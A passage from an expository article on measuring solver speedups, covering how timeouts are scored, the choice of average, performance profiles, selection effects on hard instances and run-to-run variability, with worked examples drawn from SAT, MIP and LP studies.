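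A penalty multiplier above 1 replaces the lower bound with a guess, which can be too high. Suppose the old solver would need 1,500 seconds on an instance. PAR-10 counts the run as 10,000 seconds if the limit is 1,000 seconds, but as 1,500 if the limit is 2,000 and the run finishes. Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden (2022) point out in *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions* that a solver's penalised score can improve simply because the tester waited longer, and they object that the multiplier is arbitrary. Since nothing in the data limits the multiplier, a researcher can make the speedup as large as desired whenever the old solver has more timeouts than the new one.

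For the same reason, penalised scores from different experiments are hard to compare. *Algorithm Selection on a Meta Level* (2021), a paper on programs that choose a solver for each instance, warns that PAR-10 scores vary drastically between data sets. The paper rescales them so that the virtual best solver scores 0 and the best single solver scores 1. The rescaled scores help to compare selection methods, but they no longer measure how many times faster one program is than another.

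How timeouts are counted matters less when they are rare. Koch and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Achterberg and Wunderling that compared versions of CPLEX on 2,928 MIP models and found an average speedup of 4.71. The old version reached the 10,000-second limit on 732 models and the new one on 87. If the average counted each timeout as 10,000 seconds, PAR-10 would have multiplied the speedup by 10^((732 − 87)/2,928), or about 1.66, raising it to about 7.8. That increase is substantial, but small compared with the fivefold or sixfold increases in the MIP study covering 2001 to 2020.

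Some runs fail because the program runs out of memory, so there is no running time to estimate. When the linear program zib03 became public in January 2008, no available code could solve it, and suitable methods needed about 256 GB of memory. In 2009, Christian Bliek solved it with a CPLEX run that took 139 days. Koch and colleagues report that modern codes on an 88-core machine solve it in 16.5 hours, about 200 times faster. However, they describe the progress from 2008 to 2009 as infinite, and no penalty for the failed runs can turn that into a meaningful average.

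### Counting solved instances

The simplest way to avoid guessing running times for unfinished runs is to count how many instances each solver finishes within the time limit. Koch and colleagues describe a 2010 study by Andrea Lodi that ran two versions of CPLEX on the same hardware with a limit of 30,000 seconds. The 1991 version solved 15.0% of 1,852 MIP instances, and the 2007 version solved 67.1%.

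The later version solved about 4.5 times as many instances, while Lodi's average speedup, on a slightly smaller set of 1,734 instances, was 67.9. A count of solved instances cannot be converted into a speedup factor without knowing how running times are spread across the instances. The count also leaves out any improvement on instances that both versions solve, and it depends on the limit, as the five-instance example shows.

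| Time limit | Solved by old solver | Solved by new solver |
|---|---|---|
| **10 s** | 1 | 1 |
| **100 s** | 2 | 4 |
| **1,000 s** | 3 | 5 |
| **24 hours** | 3 | 5 |

With a ten-second time limit, the solvers look equally good. With 100 seconds, the new one solves twice as many instances as the old one, and with 24 hours its lead is five to three.

A cumulative curve plots the number of instances a solver has finished against time, so it shows the count at every possible time limit instead of just one. The vertical distance between two curves is the difference in solved instances at a given limit, and the horizontal distance is how much longer one solver needs to reach the same count. In the example, the old solver needs a limit of 1,000 seconds to solve three instances, 20 times the 50 seconds the new one needs. The old solver never reaches four instances, so its curve stops at three. Readers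 can therefore see where the data end, which a single penalised score would hide.

The horizontal distance between the curves does not always measure a speedup on particular problems, because the two solvers may have solved different instances. If the old solver finishes only instance A, the new one finishes only instance B, and both take the same time, their curves are identical.

Curves also help separate the effects of hardware and software. Running every solver twelve times faster increases the number of solved instances as much as making the time limit twelve times longer. In the study by Koch and colleagues, the old solvers needed between two and 24 hours on only 14 instances, so a computer twelve times faster would have let them solve few additional instances in two hours. Koch and colleagues conclude that faster machines mainly shorten the running times of instances that are already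 solvable, while better algorithms make new instances solvable.

This pattern does not hold for every solver. In the SAT test by Fichte and colleagues, the new computer more than doubled the number of instances that the old solver siege finished. Many of siege's unfinished runs must have been close enough to completion for a faster machine to finish them. The gain from faster hardware depends on how steeply the old solver's count of finished instances rises with running time near the limit.

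### How the SAT Competition scores timeouts

In 2016 the SAT Competition still ranked solvers by the number of instances solved (*SAT Competition 2016*, 2017). The competition's rules (2018) list PAR-2 as unchanged from the year before, so it had switched to PAR-2 by 2017.

The SAT Competition still scores all tracks by PAR-2, according to its *Competition Tracks* page. In the main track, each solver has 5,000 seconds per instance. Its score is the sum of its running times in seconds on solved instances, plus 10,000 for each unsolved one, and the lowest score wins. The penalty can also apply to runs that finish. In 2020, a main-track solver that found a formula unsatisfiable also had to supply a proof, and the instance counted as unsolved if the checker could not validate the proof within 45,000 seconds (Froleyks, Heule and colleagues, 2021, *SAT Competition 2020*).

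The organisers chose PAR-2 to reward both speed and the number of instances solved. Heule, Järvisalo and Suda (2019), in *SAT Race 2019*, describe the multiplier as a balance between the two. As the multiplier grows, the ranking approaches one based only on the number solved, because no amount of speed can make up for an extra timeout.

The 2019 results show that the balance can decide the winner. In one ranking, CaDiCaL solved 244 instances, but a solver by Stepan Kochemazov and colleagues won on PAR-2 with 241 because it was faster on the instances it finished. The published scores for what appears to be the same ranking are 4,583 points per instance for CaDiCaL and 4,525 for the winner. If these are averages over the 400 instances with a 5,000-second limit, CaDiCaL would have won with any multiplier above about 3.5.

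The SAT Competition (2009) had examined this problem ten years earlier, when it asked entrants to vote on a scoring rule and showed how several candidate rules would rank solvers from 2007. One rule added up the logarithms of the running times, much like a geometric mean. On one group of instances, minisat solved 71 and SATzilla solved 69, but SATzilla ranked higher under the logarithmic rule with penalties of 10, 100 and 1,000. Minisat overtook it only at 10,000. Under a rule that added up the running times themselves, minisat was ahead at every penalty tried. The effect of a penalty therefore depends on the kind of average used.

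The organisers also wanted each solver's score to depend only on its own results. This helps measure progress because a researcher can run an earlier winner on the same instances and hardware and add its score without changing the other solvers' scores.

Graham and colleagues make the penalty easier to think about by imagining two algorithms run on 100 integer programs. Algorithm A solves 99 of them in one second each, then runs for ten days on the last one without finishing. Algorithm B runs for ten days on every program and solves none. Nobody knows the true average running times, and A's last run might take a century, but almost anyone would choose A because users need an answer before it is time to give up.

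One approach gives each running time a utility, from 1 for an immediate answer down to 0 for no answer by the limit, and compares algorithms by their average utility. If a user would be equally happy with an answer after ten minutes or a gamble with a 70% chance of an immediate answer and a 30% chance of none, the ten-minute answer has a utility of 0.7. A delivery company that has to send out its drivers in the morning will have a different utility function from a chip manufacturer that can wait weeks to verify a design.

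With a fixed time limit, the competition's scoring rules can be written as utility functions. Counting solved instances gives every answer before the limit a utility of 1. Under PAR-2, the utility falls steadily from 1 to 0.5 as the running time approaches the limit, and a timeout has a utility of 0. Under PAR-10, it falls only to 0.9. The multiplier, 2 or 10, reflects how much users care about speed compared with getting an answer at all. A speedup factor requires an estimate of how long the unfinished runs would have taken, which the multiplier does not provide.

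A percentage change in PAR-2 is similarly hard to interpret. SMT-COMP (2026), a competition for solvers that handle an extension of SAT, lets a solver built on someone else's program win a division only if it improves the original's PAR-2 score by at least 10%. Suppose the original takes almost no time on the instances it solves. The new version must then solve five more instances if the original solves 50 of 100, but only one more if the original solves 90.

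Organisers of 15 automated reasoning competitions discussed evaluation methods at a week-long seminar in October 2025. According to Schloss Dagstuhl's *Competitions and Empirical Evaluations in Automated Reasoning* (2025), they recognised that no universal method exists and wanted competitions to report different measures, even when those measures conflict.

### Estimating the missing times

Survival analysis is a branch of statistics that can use censored times without replacing them with a fixed number. Medical researchers use it for patients who outlive a study. For solvers, the event is the end of the run, and the survival function gives the probability that a run is still going after a certain time.

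*Too much information* (2022), a study of SAT solvers, uses the Kaplan–Meier estimator because waiting for every run to finish would have taken too much computation. The estimator starts with 100% of runs unfinished. Each time a run finishes, the estimator multiplies the current percentage by the share of runs still under observation that did not finish at that moment.

Suppose the old solver's times are again 10, 100 and 1,000 seconds, but the researcher stopped one of the other two runs after 500 seconds and the other after 24 hours. The estimated share still running changes as follows:

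- After 10 seconds, one of five runs has finished, which leaves 80%.
- After 100 seconds, one of the remaining four has finished, which leaves 80% × 3/4 = 60%.
- After 1,000 seconds, one of the two runs still under observation has finished, which leaves 60% × 1/2 = 30%.

The Kaplan–Meier estimator gives an estimate that the solver finishes 70% of instances within 1,000 seconds. A simple count gives 60% because it treats the run stopped at 500 seconds as a failure at 1,000. The Kaplan–Meier estimator instead assumes that this run had the same chance of finishing as the others still running when it was stopped.

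When every run has the same limit, as is normal in a benchmark, the estimator adds nothing to the cumulative curve up to that limit. It can still give a median if at least half of the runs finish. In the original five-instance example, the median is 1,000 seconds for the old solver and 50 for the new one, so the ratio is 20 for any limit above 1,000 seconds, with or without a penalty. The median would not have helped Koch and colleagues on the full 2017 set, because the old solvers finished fewer than half of the instances and their median is some unknown time above 24 hours.

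Estimating the average speedup requires an assumption about what would happen to unfinished runs after the time limit. One simple assumption is that each doubling of the limit would leave the same fraction of them unfinished. In the five-instance example with a 24-hour limit, the estimated speedup depends heavily on that fraction.

| Share still unfinished after each doubling | Typical true time of a timeout | Average speedup |
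|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 2.7 times the limit | 56 |
| **71%** | 7.4 times the limit | 84 |
| **93%** | about 22,000 times the limit | about 2,050 |

The typical time is a geometric mean. The five instances cannot show which row is right because they contain no information about running times beyond 24 hours. PAR-10 would be correct if about 74% of the unfinished runs remained unfinished after each doubling of the running time.

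Real data can also produce an implausible estimate. The timeout shares implied by the MIP study fall from 78% at one hour to 69% at 24 hours, so about 97% of unfinished runs remain unfinished after each doubling of the time limit. If that continued indefinitely, the average speedup would be over a billion. This mainly shows that extending a nearly flat curve far beyond the last observation is unreliable.

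Researchers who predict solver running times face the same difficulty. *SATzilla* (2011), which describes a program that picks the most promising SAT solver for each formula, uses a method by Schmee and Hahn that treats the time limit as a lower bound for censored runs, those stopped at the limit. The method fits a model to the data, predicts how long each censored run would have taken, fits the model again with these predictions in place of the missing times, and repeats. Tornede and colleagues object that versions of this method assume normally distributed running times, whereas solvers often have heavy-tailed ones, in which a few runs take far longer than the rest. A normal distribution makes such runs almost impossible, so assuming one will tend to put the missing times too close to the limit. They also warn that dropping censored runs or counting them at the limit can make a model too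 optimistic.

A more direct approach is to look at how far an unfinished run had progressed. *Log-Driven Semantic Tuning for Mixed Integer Programming Solvers* estimates the remaining time from the log that a MIP solver writes as it works. The log lists how many nodes the solver has processed, how many remain open, and the gap between its best solution and the best proven bound. The method uses these figures to estimate the final number of nodes, then multiplies the number still to come by the recent time per node. In a test on 34 pairs of solver settings, the estimate put 26 pairs in the right order. Another measure, based on how quickly the solver closes the gap, ordered 17 pairs correctly, the number expected by chance.

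This estimate is designed for runs that are close to finishing, on instances that the solver's default settings can complete. It might help with an old solver that narrowly misses the time limit. Most of the old solvers' timeouts in the MIP study were probably not near misses, since raising the limit from two hours to 24 let few more runs finish.

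## What does an average speedup show, and what does it hide?

After dealing with the unfinished runs, researchers usually average the remaining speedup factors. How they average them matters a great deal when the factors are far apart. Koch and colleagues give the following times for their nine selected MIP instances, with the old programs on a Pentium III and the new ones on a modern PC.

| Instance | Old program and computer | New program and computer | Speedup factor |
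|---|---|---|---|
| **nw04** | 54 s | 1.62 s | 33 |
| **mas76** | 198 s | 3.50 s | 57 |
| **neos-1122047** | 79 s | 1.28 s | 62 |
| **mod011** | 926 s | 5.77 s | 160 |
| **air05** | 440 s | 2.11 s | 209 |
| **qiu** | 1,393 s | 1.49 s | 935 |
| **cap6000** | 268 s | 0.10 s | 2,680 |
| **bell5** | 411 s | 0.03 s | 13,700 |
| **neos1171737** | 116,745 s | 2.67 s | 43,725 |

The same times produce very different averages.

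| Method | Average speedup |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of the nine factors | 6,840 |
| Total old time divided by total new time | 6,490 |
| Geometric mean of the nine factors | 565 |
| Ratio of shifted geometric means, with a shift of 10 seconds | 300 |
| Median factor | 209 |
| Arithmetic mean of new time as a share of old time, then inverted | 118 |

The highest figure is 58 times the lowest.

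### Why researchers multiply speedup factors instead of adding them

The arithmetic mean of speedup factors depends on which program serves as the reference. Suppose solver X takes 1 second on one instance and 1,000 seconds on another, while solver Y takes 10 and 100 seconds. Y's times divided by X's are 10 and 0.1, which average 5.05, so X appears about five times as fast. X's times divided by Y's are 0.1 and 10, which also average 5.05, so Y appears about five times as fast. *Choosing the Right Mean*, a textbook supplement, describes a similar case and points out that the two conclusions cannot both be correct.

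The geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n factors, gives 1 for X and Y in both directions. For the nine real instances it gives 565 in both directions, whereas the arithmetic mean gives 6,840 or 118, depending on the direction. If a study measures a hardware factor and an algorithm factor on the same instances, the product of their geometric means also equals the geometric mean of the total speedup. This does not always hold for arithmetic means.

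Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, first made the case for using geometric means in computer benchmarks. They warned that arithmetic means of normalized results (times divided by a reference machine's times) lead to mistaken conclusions.

The other advantage of the geometric mean is that one long run cannot dominate the result. The instance neos1171737 accounts for 97% of the old programs' total time. Leaving it out reduces the speedup in total time from 6,490 to 237, but the geometric mean only from 565 to 328.

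### The case for total time

Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, objected that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong". In Smith's view, the time a computer takes to finish a given amount of work is what matters. The times of X and Y above are those of two computers in one of Smith's examples. Their geometric means are equal, but X needs 1,001 seconds in total to run both programs and Y needs 110.

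Smith also used Fleming and Wallace's own example to argue against them. One processor takes 10 units of time on a program with a weight of 60% and 80 units on a program with a weight of 40%. Its weighted average time is 38, compared with 28 and 32 for two other processors, so it is the slowest. By weighted geometric mean, however, it is the fastest, with 23.0 compared with 26.4 and 30.3. Smith solved the reference problem by adding up the times before dividing, since a ratio of totals, like a ratio of geometric means, does not depend on the reference.

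Smith is right about users who know which jobs they will run and how often. A company that solves the same 50 models every night should compare total times. But the MIPLIB committee chose its instances for variety rather than to represent one user's workload, and their total running time would mostly depend on the few hardest ones, and on the time limit if some runs don't finish. A geometric mean therefore better summarizes progress across many kinds of problem, though it does not predict how much sooner a particular user's work will be done.

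### Short runs and the shifted geometric mean

The geometric mean has its own weakness with very short runs. A drop from 1 second to 0.1 seconds counts as much as a drop from 1,000 seconds to 100, although most users would hardly notice the first. Timing errors also matter more in short runs. A reading of 0.06 seconds for bell5 instead of 0.03 would have halved its speedup factor.

Most solver benchmarks therefore use a shifted geometric mean, which adds a constant s to every time before averaging and subtracts it at the end. For n running times t1 to tn, the formula is:

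((t1 + s) × (t2 + s) × … × (tn + s))^(1/n) − s

The reported speedup is the old program's shifted mean time divided by the new program's. The shift, typically 10 seconds according to Mittelmann, keeps very small times from skewing the result.

Suppose an old program takes 1 second on one instance and 1,000 seconds on another, and a new program takes 0.1 seconds and 500 seconds. The speedup factors are 10 and 2.

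| Method | Old average or total | New average or total | Speedup | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No shift** | 31.6 s | 7.1 s | 4.5 | By what factor did running times typically fall, however short the runs? |
| **Shift of 1 s** | 43.7 s | 22.5 s | 1.9 | How much did typical times fall if fractions of a second hardly matter? |
| **Shift of 10 s** | 95.4 s | 61.8 s | 1.5 | How much did typical times fall if a few seconds hardly matter? |
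| **Total time** | 1,001 s | 500.1 s | 2.0 | How much sooner does the computer finish both instances? |

The ratio of 1.5 is smaller than either speedup factor. Adding the shift of 10 makes the short instance's times 11 and 10.1 seconds, which are almost equal, but the instance still counts as half of the set. A ratio of shifted geometric means can therefore lie outside the range of the speedup factors, so it is not an average of them.

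A larger shift can produce a larger speedup. As the shift grows, the shifted geometric mean approaches the arithmetic mean of the times, so the speedup approaches the ratio of total times. In this example, the speedup is lowest at a shift of about 20 seconds, then rises to 1.6 at 100 seconds and 1.8 at 1,000 seconds.

The shift can also distort a comparison between computers. Suppose the times above come from a fast computer, and a slow one takes exactly 20 times as long on every run. With a shift of 10 seconds on both computers, the averages are as follows.

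| | Slow computer | Fast computer | Apparent hardware factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old program** | 765 s | 95 s | 8.0 |
| **New program** | 337 s | 62 s | 5.4 |
| **Apparent algorithm factor** | 2.3 | 1.5 | |

The true hardware factor is 20 throughout, and without a shift the algorithm factor would be 4.5 on both computers. The distortion arises because a 10-second shift represents 20 times as much work on the fast computer as on the slow one. Using a 200-second shift on the slow computer would remove it. The distortion is small when nearly all runs take much longer than the shift, but short runs become more common as solvers and computers improve.

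A change can improve the total time but worsen the shifted geometric mean, or the reverse. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Luo, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested several methods of tuning the settings of the solver COPT on the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark set. They stopped each run after 30 minutes and counted timeouts as 1,800 seconds. Their own method, APEC, is an AI agent that reads the solver's logs.

| Tuning method | Mean time | Speedup in mean time | Speedup with a 10-second shift |
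|---|---|---|---|
| **Default settings** | 410 s | 1 | 1 |
| **APEC** | 333 s | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| **GRIMIP** | 399 s | 1.03 | 1.16 |
| **SMAC** | 413 s | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| **Random search** | 425 s | 0.97 | 1.06 |

The settings found by SMAC and by random search solved slightly fewer instances than the default settings. Their mean time was slightly worse, but their shifted geometric mean was better. A run that goes from ten minutes to the 30-minute limit adds 20 minutes to the total, which can cancel out many small savings. In a geometric mean, the same run counts as a slowdown by a factor of about three, which a few modest speedups can offset.

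### Very different instances behind one figure

The average algorithm factor of 50 for MIP describes few individual instances well. On nw04, the old and new virtual best solvers both took about two seconds on the modern PC, so the 33-fold speedup came almost entirely from the computer. At the other extreme, dividing the total speedup on neos1171737 by a typical hardware factor of 20 gives an algorithm factor of about 2,200. The old solver searched 28,354 nodes on that instance, and the new one needed only one.

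A solver can get faster without searching fewer nodes. On air05, the new solver searched slightly more nodes than the old one (2,189 instead of 1,961), but the new system was 209 times faster. After allowing for hardware, the new solver was about ten times faster, presumably because it processes each node much faster. An average combines such improvements with cases like nw04, where nothing improved.

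The largest speedup factors are the least certain. Koch and colleagues could measure time only to the nearest second in their main comparison, and their plots show any shorter time as one second. The old solvers had taken as long as 6,000 seconds on some of those instances. If the new solver needed a tenth of a second on an instance that had taken 6,000, the true factor was 60,000 instead of 6,000.

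### When one model counts several times

A plain geometric mean gives every instance the same weight, but instances are not always independent. Suppose a test set has five versions of one scheduling model and five unrelated models. A new solver is 100 times faster on each version of the scheduling model and twice as fast on everything else. The geometric mean speedup over the ten instances is 14, but it would be 3.8 if the scheduling model counted only once.

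Groups of similar instances can seriously skew the average speedup on a raw collection. Gleixner and colleagues sorted the 5,721 MIPLIB submissions into 561 groups of instances built on the same or a very similar model. Of these groups, 261 contained a single instance and 117 contained more than ten. The largest group, with 360 production-planning instances, made up 6.3% of all submissions. If a solver's speedup on that group were 100 times its speedup on the rest, the group would raise the geometric mean speedup by about a third.

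The MIPLIB committee's limits on group size remove most of this effect, but researchers often add their own instances. Koch and colleagues included three large energy-system models from their current research among their 60 LP instances, to have some hard instances that had not appeared in any benchmark. If the speedup on all three were ten times the speedup on the rest, counting them as three instances instead of one would raise the average by only about 8%.

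Giving each model family the same weight is not necessarily better. A family may be large because many companies solve that kind of problem, and a user might then want it to count for more. Smith's weights, which represent each program's share of the real work, would determine how much each family should count, but no figures for those shares exist for MIP users as a whole.

### The best and the worst available solver

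The average also depends on which solvers' running times a study uses. On MIPLIB 2010, Gleixner and colleagues found a speedup of 2.70 for the virtual best solver and 3.62 for the virtual worst solver. Both figures are ratios of shifted geometric means, with a shift of one second.

| | April 2011 | December 2018 | Speedup | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Virtual best solver** | 36.3 s | 13.5 s | 2.70 | 14% |
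| **Virtual worst solver** | 113.0 s | 31.3 s | 3.62 | 18% |

The first row shows the gain for a user who always picks the faster program, and the second for one who always picks the slower. The published figure of roughly 16% a year lies between the two. On average, the slower program took 3.1 times as long as the faster one in 2011 and 2.3 times as long by 2018.

A virtual best solver's time can stay the same even when every solver improves. Consider again two solvers, one that takes 10 seconds on the first instance and 1,000 on the second, and another that takes the reverse. Each solver's developers then adopt the other's technique, and both solvers take 10 seconds on both instances. Each solver is now ten times faster by geometric mean, and the virtual worst solver is 100 times faster. The virtual best solver has not improved, because it already took 10 seconds on both instances.

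Comparing the best results from two groups of programs can also exaggerate progress if the new group is larger. For MIP, the old virtual solver of Koch and colleagues took the better of two programs. The new one took the best of six runs, from three programs each run with one thread and with eight. Suppose every run has an even chance of taking 10 or 1,000 seconds, independently of the others. The geometric mean time is then 32 seconds for the best of two runs and 11 seconds for the best of six, so the larger group appears three times faster although no program has improved. Real programs tend to be slow on the same instances, so the true effect is smaller. Part of it is also a real benefit, since users in 2020 had more good programs to choose from.

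Someone who owns only one program may see a much smaller gain than a virtual best solver implies. On mas76, the fastest new run took 3.5 seconds, which gives the speedup of 57 in the first table. The slowest new program took 45 seconds on one thread, only 4.4 times faster than the old system. Koch and colleagues similarly note that a given algorithm in a given LP solver often did not get faster, but that the fastest choice today beats the fastest choice of 20 years ago.

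### Performance profiles

*Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles* (Dolan and Moré, 2002) proposed the main alternative to an average, the performance profile. For each instance, the researcher divides every solver's time by the fastest time in the comparison. A solver's profile is a curve that shows, for each factor f, the share of instances it solved within f times the fastest time. At f = 1, the curve gives the share of instances on which the solver was fastest, and for large f it levels off at the share the solver finished at all.

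A performance profile needs no penalty for unfinished runs, and changing the result on one of n instances moves a solver's curve by at most 1/n. It also shows trade-offs that an average would hide. In one of Dolan and Moré's tests, LOQO was the fastest solver on about 61% of the problems. SNOPT was the fastest less often but solved more than 90% of them, the highest share of the four solvers tested.

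*Benchmarking Optimization Algorithms with Quality Profiles and Test Set Profiles* (2026) describes performance profiles as among the most widely adopted tools in continuous optimization, where variables need not be whole numbers. But the profiles can mislead readers who compare more than two solvers, as Gould and Scott (2016) show with an invented example in *A Note on Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software*.

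| Running time on | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 | Problem 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Solver A** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Solver B** | 1.5 | 1.2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| **Solver C** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 |

When all three solvers are compared, C takes at most twice the fastest time on three of the five problems and B on only two, so C looks better than B. When A is removed, B meets that limit on all five problems and C still on only three. The ranking changes even though B's and C's running times do not, because the curves compare each solver's time with the fastest time on each problem, and A was the fastest on four of the five.

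The same reversal occurred in a real test on 207 least-squares problems. The solver mi35 had the lowest of the three curves for factors up to 5, so it looked like the worst. Once Gould and Scott removed the leading solver, mi35 beat the remaining one for all factors up to 10. They suggest drawing a series of graphs, removing the best solver each time until two are left. *Nested Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software* (2018) addresses the same flaw.

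Mittelmann avoids performance profiles in his public benchmarks for this reason. Comparing N programs properly with them would take N − 1 graphs, so his June 2018 comparison of six programs would have needed five. He instead uses shifted geometric means, as commercial solver developers do. His benchmark page still states this policy. Each program's mean depends only on its own running times. In the example by Gould and Scott, B's geometric mean is 2.8 and C's is 4.4, whether or not A is included.

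The flaw does not affect a comparison between one old solver and one new one. If the new solver is always faster, the old solver's profile shows how the speedup factors are distributed. On the nine instances that Koch and colleagues timed, the old system took at most 100 times as long as the new one on three, at most 1,000 times as long on six and at most 10,000 times as long on seven. These counts are much more informative than an average speedup of 565, but they don't give a single factor to compare with the gain from hardware. The flaw matters again if a researcher adds a solver from 2010 to a graph of solvers from 2001 and 2020. The 2001 and 2010 curves would then mostly show how far each solver is behind the 2020 one, so a reader could not reliably infer how much progress came before 2010.

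## Why are reported gains larger on hard problems, and how much is chance?

Studies of solver progress often report a much larger speedup on hard instances than on the whole test set. Koch and colleagues summarise two examples, both comparing versions of CPLEX. Bixby and four colleagues (2004) ran CPLEX 5.0 from 1997 and CPLEX 8.0 from 2002 on 758 MIP instances. The newer version was about 12 times faster on average, but 528 times faster on the instances that had taken the older one more than 27 hours. The 2013 study by Achterberg and Wunderling, described earlier, continued the comparison up to CPLEX 12.5. The average speedup was 4.71, but it was as much as 78.6 on instances that were challenging for version 8.0. These figures are probably too low, because the old version timed out far more often than the new one.

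Reported gains may be larger on hard problems because new algorithms help most there, or because of how researchers select instances. If they pick instances because the old solver was slow on them, they also pick runs that were slow by chance, so the new solver will look better even if nothing has improved.

### Why better algorithms help more on large searches

Suppose a new technique settles half of a problem's yes-or-no decisions before the search begins. A problem with 10 decisions shrinks from 1,024 possible combinations to 32, and one with 20 decisions shrinks from 1,048,576 to 1,024. If running time is proportional to the number of combinations, the technique speeds up the small problem by a factor of 32 and the large one by a factor of 1,024. Easy instances also have less room for improvement, because a solver must read the model and solve at least one LP however good its search is.

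Some of the evidence for this explanation groups problems by size instead of running time. In a 2002 study of LP solvers, Bixby found an average speedup of 2.3 between 1997 and 2001 over 677 instances, but more than 20 on models with over 500,000 rows. A model's size is known before any solver runs, so unlucky runs cannot have affected the grouping. LP solvers do not search a tree, so this supports the general pattern but not the specific mechanism in the example.

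### How selecting slow runs creates a gain

The earlier example of users who submit only their slow models also applies to a researcher who sorts benchmark results by the old solver's time. In that example, two equally good solvers each take either 10 or 1,000 seconds, independently and with even odds, so the four possible pairs of times are equally likely.

| Old solver | New solver | Speedup factor |
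|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 10 s | 1 |
| 10 s | 1,000 s | 1/100 |
| 1,000 s | 10 s | 100 |
| 1,000 s | 1,000 s | 1 |

The geometric mean of the four factors is 1, as it should be. If the researcher keeps only the "hard" outcomes, the average depends on the rule for what counts as hard.

| Rule for a hard instance | Factors kept | Average speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Old solver took 1,000 s | 100 and 1 | 10 |
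| New solver took 1,000 s | 1/100 and 1 | 1/10 |
| Slower of the two took 1,000 s | 1/100, 100 and 1 | 1 |

The figure of 528 comes from the first rule, so part of it may be due to chance. In the example, a slow run takes 100 times as long as a fast one, and the false gain is the square root of that ratio, 10. Raising a true speedup of 12 to 528 requires a further factor of 44, so luck would have to change running times by a factor of 44², or about 1,900, on a typical hard instance. Some instances vary that much, but many hardly vary at all, so most of the larger gain is probably real.

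*Multi-Row Presolve Reductions in Mixed Integer Programming* (Achterberg, Bixby and colleagues, 2014) uses the third rule in tests of Gurobi. Each difficulty group contains the models that at least one of two versions solved within 10,000 seconds and on which the slower version needed at least a certain time. Achterberg and Wunderling present their results in a similar form, so they presumably grouped their models in the same way.

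The third rule guarantees that two equally good solvers come out equal, but luck can still exaggerate a real gain. Suppose the new solver is exactly twice as fast, taking 5 or 500 seconds. If the slower solver must take at least 100 seconds, three of the four outcomes count and the geometric mean speedup is 2, which is correct. If it must take at least 1,000 seconds, only the two outcomes with a slow old run count. Their speedups are 200 and 2, which have a geometric mean of 20. When the new solver is much faster, the old one is nearly always the slower of the two, so the third rule selects almost the same instances as the first. This could have raised the 78.6 somewhat.

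The Gurobi tests suggest that the effect is too small to explain the whole pattern. Achterberg and colleagues switched off one feature at a time and measured how much slower the solver became. In one test they switched off presolve, which simplifies a model before the search. In another they switched off only parallel row detection, a small part of presolve that looks for constraints that are multiples of one another.

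| Time needed by the slower version | Slowdown without presolve | Slowdown without parallel row detection |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 1.60 | 1.01 |
| At least 1 s | 2.55 | 1.02 |
| At least 10 s | 3.10 | 1.02 |
| At least 100 s | 3.88 | 1.02 |
| At least 1,000 s | 4.89 | 0.97 |

The slowdown grows with difficulty for presolve but not for parallel row detection. In the hardest group, switching off presolve made 427 models at least 10% slower and 41 at least 10% faster. Switching off parallel row detection made 72 slower and 80 faster, which is about the split expected by chance. The figure of 4.89 is probably an underestimate, because 289 of the 486 hardest models reached the time limit without presolve and only 11 did with it.

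### Multiplying the gains of successive versions

Changing the set of instances from one version comparison to the next can also inflate the total speedup. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) describes a test of twelve CPLEX releases, from 1.2 to 11, on 1,892 models with a 30,000-second time limit. For each pair of consecutive releases, Bixby kept the models that at least one of the two solved, counted timeouts as 30,000 seconds and averaged the speedup factors. Multiplying these averages gave a total speedup of over 29,000. Yet Lodi's direct comparison of the first and last of these releases, with the same time limit, gave the average speedup of 67.9 mentioned earlier.

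Two models and three releases are enough to show how such a gap can arise. The time limit here is 1,000 seconds.

| | Release 1 | Release 2 | Release 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model P** | 100 s | 1 s | 1 s |
| **Model Q** | timeout | timeout | 10 s |

Neither of the first two releases solves Q, so the first comparison uses only P and gives a speedup of 100. The second comparison uses both models, with speedups of 1 on P and 100 on Q, and gives an average of 10. Multiplying the two results gives 1,000, but a direct comparison of releases 1 and 3 gives 100 on each model. The multiplied figure is higher because it treats the early progress on P as if it had also occurred on Q.

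Lodi's figure is probably too low, because the 1991 release solved so few instances that the average must include many timeouts. But Bixby calls the 29,000 a projected improvement, and it is not an average speedup over any fixed set of models. He then multiplies it by 16.2 for Gurobi's progress up to 2012, which gives about 470,000. The estimate of 780,000 by 2015, which the statistics paper mentioned earlier repeats, probably comes from a later multiplication of the same kind.

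### How much running times vary by chance

Performance variability means large changes in running time caused by changes that should not matter, such as reordering the constraints. To measure it, Adegbindin, Dietrich and colleagues (*When Solvers Get Moody*, 2026) ran the academic solver SCIP 100 times on each of 1,009 MIPLIB 2017 instances, changing only the random seed. The seed is a number that sets the solver's arbitrary choices and, in this test, the order of the variables and constraints. On the instance neos-2624317-amur, most runs finished in well under a minute, but 11 reached the four-hour limit. A researcher who drew one of those 11 runs for an old solver and a typical run for a new one would measure a more than 240-fold speedup by chance.

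Ties are a common cause. When two variables look equally good to branch on, a solver may take the first in the list, so reordering the variables can lead to a completely different search tree. Rounding can have the same effect, because a difference in the last digit may reverse a close comparison.

The LP solution can also differ from run to run, because many LPs have several optimal bases (the simplex method's descriptions of a solution). *Mitigating Performance Variability in Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers via LP State Steering* (Adegbindin, Dietrich and Pender, 2026) explains that these bases give the same bound but can leave the search with different fractional variables to branch on.

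Since rounding depends partly on the chip and the compiler, moving a program to another computer can change its search. In an example from 2008, CPLEX solved the instance 10teams in 0.41 seconds without branching on a Linux system, but needed 41.39 seconds and 1,426 nodes on an AIX system. In their paper on academic solvers, Koch and colleagues report that when the old solver SIP was recompiled for a modern Intel machine, its node counts matched the original results on all but three of 59 instances. With CPLEX 5.0.1 as the MIP solver, any change to the compiler options changed the node count.

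A hardware factor measured on a few MIP instances can therefore include luck in the search as well as machine speed. The network simplex experiment described earlier avoided this problem because the program took the same number of steps on both machines.

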